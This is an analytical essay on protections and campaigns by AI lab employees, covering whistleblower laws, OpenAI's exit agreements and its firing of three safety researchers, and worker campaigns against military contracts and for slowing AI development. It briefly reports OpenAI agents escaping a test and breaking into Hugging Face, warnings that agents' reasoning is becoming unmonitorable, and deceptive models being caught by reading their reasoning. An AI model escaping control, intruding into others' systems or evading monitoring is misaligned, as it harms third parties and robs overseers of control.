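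Some labs may be exempt from SB 53, which applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the institute found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so. Even where the law applies, the attorney general has no clear duty to intervene when a lab's conduct is dangerous but legal.

The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fill several of these gaps. It includes contractors and sets no minimum number of deaths. An employee who won could get the job back and twice the lost pay, or about $333,000 for the researcher who was out of work for two months. Labs couldn't make employees sign away these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the bill the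 strongest of the current proposals, mainly because many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. The bill wouldn't protect someone who went to a journalist. In its analysis of the bill, AIWI proposes protecting public disclosure when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent.

The federal AI whistleblower bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate failed to agree to start debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy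 Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Another proposal in Congress might displace SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a package drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, so employees might end up with more or less protection than under the state laws.

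The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It doesn't protect reports of danger that involve no breach, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may be a breach. The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. This would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI, but the directive doesn't cover most employees of the American labs.

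### OpenAI's exit agreements

A lab can also silence people with a contract. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed.

Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI that spring, putting nearly $2 million at risk. He wanted to be free to warn the public about the company. Sam Altman responded to the report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it should never have been there. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. No court had ruled on the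 agreements by then.

The publicity worked quickly, as we would expect from Brayden King's studies of boycotts, but OpenAI also had little reason to resist. Keeping the clause would have alarmed every employee who owned shares, and dropping it didn't delay a product or lose OpenAI a customer.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the company over risks, and not to punish people for going public after other channels had failed. According to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, they also wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 later required an anonymous channel inside large labs, but it doesn't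 protect reports to outside experts.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

On 16 April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the organisers' count. Google said they had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to its premises, and that it had confirmed the involvement of every person it fired. The organisers said that some had only watched or been nearby, and that Google was punishing dissent.

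The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Google had violated their right to act together. A year later the board had not decided the case. By then it couldn't decide any case, because President Trump had dismissed one of its members, leaving it with too few to act for most of 2025.

Microsoft fired employees over similar protests in 2025. In April two engineers interrupted its 50th-anniversary events to object to its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft fired one, whom it accused of seeking notoriety and maximum disruption. The other had already resigned, and Microsoft ended the notice period early. In May it fired an engineer who had interrupted its chief executive's speech. In August it fired four more people after protesters set up a camp at its headquarters and occupied its president's office. Microsoft said the four had seriously breached company policy and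 created safety concerns. The campaign they belonged to, No Azure for Apartheid, said the company was retaliating against them for opposing its contracts. Nobody appears to have tested these dismissals in court.

Employees fired for occupying an office have a weak legal case, whatever their cause. In 1939 the Supreme Court allowed a metals company to fire workers who had occupied its factory, even though the company had violated labour law. The Google employees whom organisers described as bystanders would have a stronger claim if they could also show that the protest concerned working conditions. A petition or a walkout is much safer than a sit-in, though it attracts less attention.

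### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the company fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

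Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described, but didn't say what it was. It denied ever having fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that Financial Express quoted in full in *OpenAI defends firing three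 safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said his manager or another official accused him on his exit call of talking too much to outside safety groups. He called the stated reason a pretext in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

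In an open letter, the three fired researchers denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's work on models that are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their dealings with outside groups with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Alexander thinks OpenAI was most likely angry about the leak and fired people close to it. That explanation fits the researchers' account, but outsiders can't check it while OpenAI keeps its evidence private.

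No court has ruled on the dispute, and the researchers' legal position would depend on which of their actions led OpenAI to dismiss them. SB 53 protects warnings to managers, so Korbak's internal complaints could qualify if he reasonably believed that unmonitorable agents posed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee can report to. If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they shared with METR, they would probably have to argue that the company had authorised them to share it.

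Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next without learning why. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's models paused until it had independent oversight.

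## Learning from worker campaigns against military and surveillance contracts

Technology workers have campaigned against military uses of AI since 2018, the longest record of AI workers trying to change what their employers sell. Their best-known victory came that year, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, and by 2026 it was supplying AI for classified military work.

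### Project Maven

In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had more footage than its analysts could watch. Most of Google's staff knew nothing about the project until early 2018, and the news site Gizmodo reported it that March.

About 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to cancel its work on Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reports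 that more than 1,000 AI researchers then signed a letter supporting them. Google might have wanted to hire many of these researchers, which made the employees' warning about talent credible.

Google resisted at first. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, and a spokesperson said most of the signatories had signed before Google could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In May about a dozen employees resigned. Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) quotes one as saying they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company.

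The protesters withheld very little work, since Google had about 85,000 employees and could easily spare a dozen. A smaller refusal, by nine engineers, may have worried managers more. Bloomberg reported in June that they had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to bid for more sensitive government work, but managers postponed it.

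On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google finished the work it had already agreed to do. The decision also cost Google little compared with the annual revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that the work might eventually bring in $250 million a year.

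Google's employees changed what their own company sold, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. Maven has since become central to how the United States fights wars, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, and the military reportedly used it to choose targets in Iran.

### The rise and fall of the AI Principles

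Pichai met the second demand on 7 June 2018 by publishing a set of AI Principles. These included a list of applications that Google would not pursue, such as weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*) and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

This policy, too, was narrower than the employees' demand. Pichai said that Google would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some required security certifications. But it later returned to large military contracts without changing the pledge. In 2021 Google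 and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the old page to show that the whole section on forbidden applications was gone. In its place, Google promised due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called this wording almost meaningless. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and cited global competition for AI leadership as a reason.

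Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed, according to Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind in 2026. Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them when the benefits look large. He has a point. Employees could compare a proposed contract with the old list and say that it broke a rule, but under the new test they can only say that executives have weighed the harms wrongly.

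Google's military business grew quickly after that. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work to a workforce of three million, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The classified agreement followed at the end of April. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Google was sharing GenAI.mil with two competitors by the end of August.

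### Why Google could take its promise back

Google made the 2018 pledge to the public in general, so nobody could sue when the company dropped it. If it had promised a customer in a signed contract never to do weapons work, it would have needed the customer's consent to change the terms. But the executives who write a policy can also delete it, and employees can only protest again.

By 2025 protesting had become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven campaign (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Job cuts across the industry had also made employees more nervous about speaking up.

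Google meanwhile had more to lose by keeping its promise. It gave up a small contract in 2018, but in 2026 it would have had to turn down classified work that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. It would also have risked the treatment Anthropic received after refusing the Pentagon's terms. A policy lasts only while a company expects to lose more by abandoning it than by keeping it, and the employees' position was weaker still because Google now also had less to lose by abandoning this one.

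The 2018 campaign did have one lasting effect that its organisers probably didn't plan. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant in March 2026 to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests. A supplier that has given in to its staff once may do so again, perhaps in the middle of a war. That reputation may have lost Google some military business, but it also gave executives a reason to show that employees no longer decided which military contracts it took.

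Some internal restraint also survived at Google. After an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had been among those selected. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to records Bloomberg reviewed for its report in The Straits Times. If staff objections influenced the review, they did so without a public pledge.

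### Microsoft's military headset

Microsoft employees tried something similar a few months after the Maven campaign and failed. In November 2018 the US Army gave the company a $480 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays information on what the wearer sees, for soldiers in combat. In February 2019 a group of employees published a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and set up an independent ethics board. About 250 people eventually signed, but they did not stop work.

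Within days, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had already told employees in October that those who objected to military work could ask to move to other projects. This let individual objectors avoid the work, but it made a collective refusal less likely because the people most willing to refuse could leave the project.

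The campaigns differed in at least three ways:

| | Google, Project Maven | Microsoft, Army headset |
|---|---|---|
| Reported initial value | At least $9 million | $480 million |
| Signatories | About 4,000 (5% of staff) | About 250 (0.2% of staff) |
| What leaving required | Letting the contract run out | Cancelling a contract signed three months earlier |

Microsoft's leaders had also publicly defended military work before the letter appeared, so giving in would have meant reversing themselves. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. But even if 5% of Microsoft's staff had signed, the company would still have had to break a new agreement with a customer it hoped to sell much more to.

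In 2021 the US Army agreed to buy headsets from Microsoft in a deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and Congress cut the programme's funding. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme over to the defence company Anduril. Problems with the product probably did more to end Microsoft's role than its employees' objections did.

### Microsoft and Israeli surveillance

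A later campaign at Microsoft was only partly responsible for a concession by the company. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, began campaigning in 2024 for Microsoft to disclose its ties to the Israeli military and end its contracts with it. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service.) The organisers said more than 1,500 employees had signed their petition. The group also held vigils and interrupted company events, and Microsoft dismissed several of the people involved.

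In May 2025 Microsoft said its review had found no evidence so far that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls, many of them in a data centre in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

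Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its reporters had drawn on information Microsoft could not examine because it had promised customers not to look at their data.

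The timing suggests that the journalists' evidence was the deciding factor. Employees had protested for more than a year without getting Microsoft to switch anything off, and the company acted 50 days after the investigation appeared. Smith also didn't need a new policy, because Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. Executives would have found it hard to explain ignoring evidence that their own rules had been broken.

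Employees still contributed by making the contracts controversial inside Microsoft and by helping the reporters find out what was happening. The protest camp and the occupation of Smith's office took place during the second review, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether they hastened the decision.

Investors probably mattered least. About 60 shareholders had asked Microsoft to report on how it checked whether customers were misusing its technology. Together they held roughly $80 million of stock, about 0.002% of the company. A shareholder proposal can attract votes from much larger funds, but Microsoft made its decision before the annual meeting in December.

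The organisers wanted Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military, but Microsoft kept most of that business. As with Maven, the customer could also switch to another supplier. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Dutch centre within days of the investigation and planned to use Amazon instead.

### The February 2026 letter

The protests of 2026 began when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

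The letter gathered signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, and Engadget later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories understood that each company might accept the Pentagon's terms for fear that a rival would do so first. But none of the signatories pledged to stop work or resign if their employer accepted, so executives could agree to the terms and expect nearly everyone to come to work the next day.

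When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on 27 February, it said the agreement protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on, though some outside analysts found large loopholes in the wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Sam Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were cancelling subscriptions and the press was hostile in the same week, so employee pressure can't fully explain the decision to renegotiate.

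On 9 March AI researchers from competing labs also supported Anthropic in court, filing a brief that argued its concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. The signatories included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and joint leader of the Gemini project. According to the New York Times report, the brief made Pentagon officials more worried that Google might later back out of a contract. The eighteen DeepMind signatures may therefore have worried the Pentagon more than the hundreds on the open letter, even though the lawsuit didn't involve Google.

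### Alex Turner's attempt to stop a contract

Turner has published an unusually detailed account of how he tried to keep Google from signing a similar deal. He doubted that petitions, sit-ins or even a hundred resignations would move Pichai. AI labs depend heavily on a few people who are hard to replace, so he looked for someone whose departure would damage Gemini and chose Dean.

Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner was asking for something Dean had already promised. To show that Dean would have support, Turner gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff. He also got several senior employees to say they would back Dean in a confrontation with Pichai. But he wanted the plan to work even if Dean acted alone. He thought a larger group might fall apart if Google offered a few members retention bonuses of, say,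 $15 million, because the others would no longer know who was still willing to leave.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Dean could put to Pichai. It called for limits on targeting and surveillance in Google's contracts and a seven-member body to review those contracts. The cloud business would hold two seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. If executives overruled the body, the company would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. The proposal would have made a broken promise visible, unlike Google's 2018 principles.

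Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the review body when they met for lunch on 17 March. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they didn't evaluate it before Google signed.

Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. That is a reasonable guess, but Turner can't know what Dean said in private or whether a threat would have worked. Dean left Google by early August, and no public evidence shows that the contract was the reason.

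### Google's classified contract

Shortly before the deal became public, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the total later reached about 1,000, which would be roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's staff. The researcher also said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter because Google had never told employees it was negotiating.

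Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, said the agreement also requires Google to adjust or remove safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's terms were stricter on surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

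The contract affects safety as well as ethics. Turner argues that labs catch deceptive models partly by having trained staff read the models' reasoning. Google's staff can't do this on a classified network, and he doubts the military will have people trained to do it.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg News, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that providing access to Google's commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. The spokesperson also said the company remained committed to human oversight. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

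Turner resigned in June. So did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, quit over military work. Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of this led Google to give up the contract.

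The October resignations did win a different concession. Kirsch and Liguori revealed that their contracts banned them from criticising Google for life. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the ban against people who left, and by 3 November it had dropped the lifelong ban for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Google gave up very little by doing this, much like OpenAI when it backed down over its own exit agreements in 2024.

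Google did not immediately change existing contracts, however. An executive assured current employees that Google would not enforce the clause, but a later executive could withdraw that assurance as easily as Google withdrew its weapons pledge. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December the company was considering amending the old contracts too.

### How often these campaigns succeed

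Nobody appears to have published a reliable success rate for tech workers' campaigns. The volunteer project Collective Action in Tech keeps a public archive of them, and *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh et al., 2022) uses such records to describe 150 actions. The paper looks closely at several successful campaigns, which can show how employees win but not how often. Calculating a success rate would also require deciding whether partial or temporary concessions count.

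Well-known campaigns against military and surveillance work give a rough idea of how much influence workers have over AI firms. In 2018 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. In 2021 Google and Amazon employees published a letter against Project Nimbus. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to end its military contracts and create a new oversight body, but the company took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

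| Campaign | Signatories | Share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | Google let the contract end and made a pledge that lasted until 2025 |
| Amazon, police facial recognition, 2018 | About 450 | Under 0.1% | Amazon paused police use two years later |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | About 250 | 0.2% | Microsoft refused |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, 2021 | About 400 | Under 0.1% | Both kept the contract |
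| DeepMind, military contracts, 2024 | Nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Google kept the contracts |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–25 | Over 1,500 | 0.7% | Microsoft disabled some services for one unit |
| Google and OpenAI, limits on military AI, February 2026 | Nearly 900 | Under 0.5% | Both signed with the Pentagon |
| Google, classified work, April 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% | Google signed |

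In three of the eight campaigns, the company later made some kind of concession. The real success rate is surely lower, because people remember the campaigns that won and many internal petitions never become public. Amazon's decision is also hard to credit to its employees, because it came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and two days after IBM abandoned general-purpose facial recognition.

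The share of staff who signed is a poor guide to whether a campaign won a concession. About 5% of DeepMind's employees signed in 2024 and won nothing, while a much smaller share of Microsoft's won a concession. In all three cases where a company conceded, the issue had become a major story outside the company, and the company could make the concession without losing much revenue. Brayden King's studies of consumer boycotts also linked publicity to concessions.

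Apart from the nine engineers at Google and a small number of people who resigned, the participants in these campaigns signed petitions and protested but kept working. The campaigns therefore provide a good deal of evidence about petitions but very little about what a strike by AI researchers could achieve.

### The union drive at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union. They began organising in February 2025, when Google deleted its weapons pledge. They want the company to restore the pledge, end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The article also reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely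 to improve Gemini substantially. There is no public sign that anyone has held one.

In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union. Only union members voted, and the number of people the 98% represents isn't public, so the figure doesn't show what most employees want. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise.

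Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

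Union recognition would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 employees. The unions need more votes for recognition than against it, and the organisers hope over half the staff will vote. As of 1 December, they expected the ballot soon.

Winning the ballot would not force Google to discuss military contracts, though the company could agree to. In May, Google described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", in a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the three subjects that British law requires an employer to negotiate after a ballot of this kind. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management now argues that employees can't use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on.

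But a British union can lawfully call a strike without the employer's recognition, so DeepMind's employees could strike for the right to refuse military projects even if Google won't negotiate over it.

Like Scott Alexander, Steinhorn's sources want researchers to use the leverage their scarcity gives them before automation reduces it. Liguori, who took part in the union effort before resigning, said that labs could not withstand a strike but that one was not close to happening.

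If the employees win a right to refuse, they should ask Google to put it in their individual employment contracts. British courts don't normally enforce an agreement between a union and an employer by itself, but an employee can sue if the employer breaks a term of their own contract. Google removed the weapons pledge by editing a web page, but it would usually need each employee's consent to remove a contract term.

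## Learning from worker campaigns over AI safety and the pace of development

Employees of the frontier labs have also campaigned over how quickly and carefully their employers build new models. In 2026 their letters and resignations drew a very large audience and the attention of Congress. But there is no public evidence that the campaigns made a lab pause training or hold back a model, and very few of the employees withheld any work.

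### The "right to warn" letter

Six of the thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account. They wanted labs to provide an anonymous way to report risks, end contracts that forbid criticism, allow open debate, and not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns, Engadget reported.

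The labs have adopted some of the letter's requests. OpenAI had dropped its lifelong ban on criticizing the company a few weeks before the letter appeared, and it published its internal policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would stop putting such bans in its severance agreements. Google DeepMind kept a lifelong ban in its contracts until two departing researchers revealed it in October 2026. None of the three is known to have accepted the letter's boldest request, that companies not punish employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

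### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. A week later, employees of rival labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They said the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can yet slow them all down together.

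The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules.

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had passed 1,200 by the next day and reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the early signatures with the number of people who listed each lab as their employer on LinkedIn:

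| Lab | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date. Anthropic, the lab whose chief executive signed, has the highest share by far. His signature may have made it easier for others to sign, or the company may hire more people who worry about the pace of development.

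### A petition that management supported

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the statement. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

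Executives had already been asking for much the same thing. In June, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause dangerous AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had recently called for an international watchdog to set standards for the most advanced models.

The employees were petitioning the government with management's support, not putting pressure on their own employers. They set no deadline and would keep working whether or not the government agreed. The labs gave up nothing by endorsing the petition, because nobody would have to slow down until governments had developed the tools and decided to use them. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signatories hid their names, so some evidently saw a risk in signing.

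In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years and gave much of the credit to its wording. The letter separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to act. It referred to "pacing" development instead of pausing or stopping it. It also avoided spelling out the danger of extinction, so signatories didn't have to agree on how bad things might get. He thinks a stronger text would have lost signatures, and that its writers got about as much as they could from the people who signed.

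The wording brought together people who wanted quite different things. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. In a post quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. If a government offered the slowdown Ball described, Gao might well think it inadequate.

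Some readers also missed the careful wording. Gold began a report for CNN by saying, wrongly, that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Opponents made the same mistake, as thezvi complained, and argued against a slowdown nobody had yet requested.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon withheld his own work by resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry, a decision he announced on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

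According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also said executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press.

His post had more than 150 million views within two days. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting his employer. If Anthropic's chief executive warns that AI is dangerously powerful, the warning may also serve to advertise it to investors, but a former employee without shares has no such motive.

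Other researchers soon spoke up. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon the same night and gave an estimate of the risk of extinction, which Gary Marcus later used as the basis of his case for a boycott. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, who left Google DeepMind the following month over its military contracts, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

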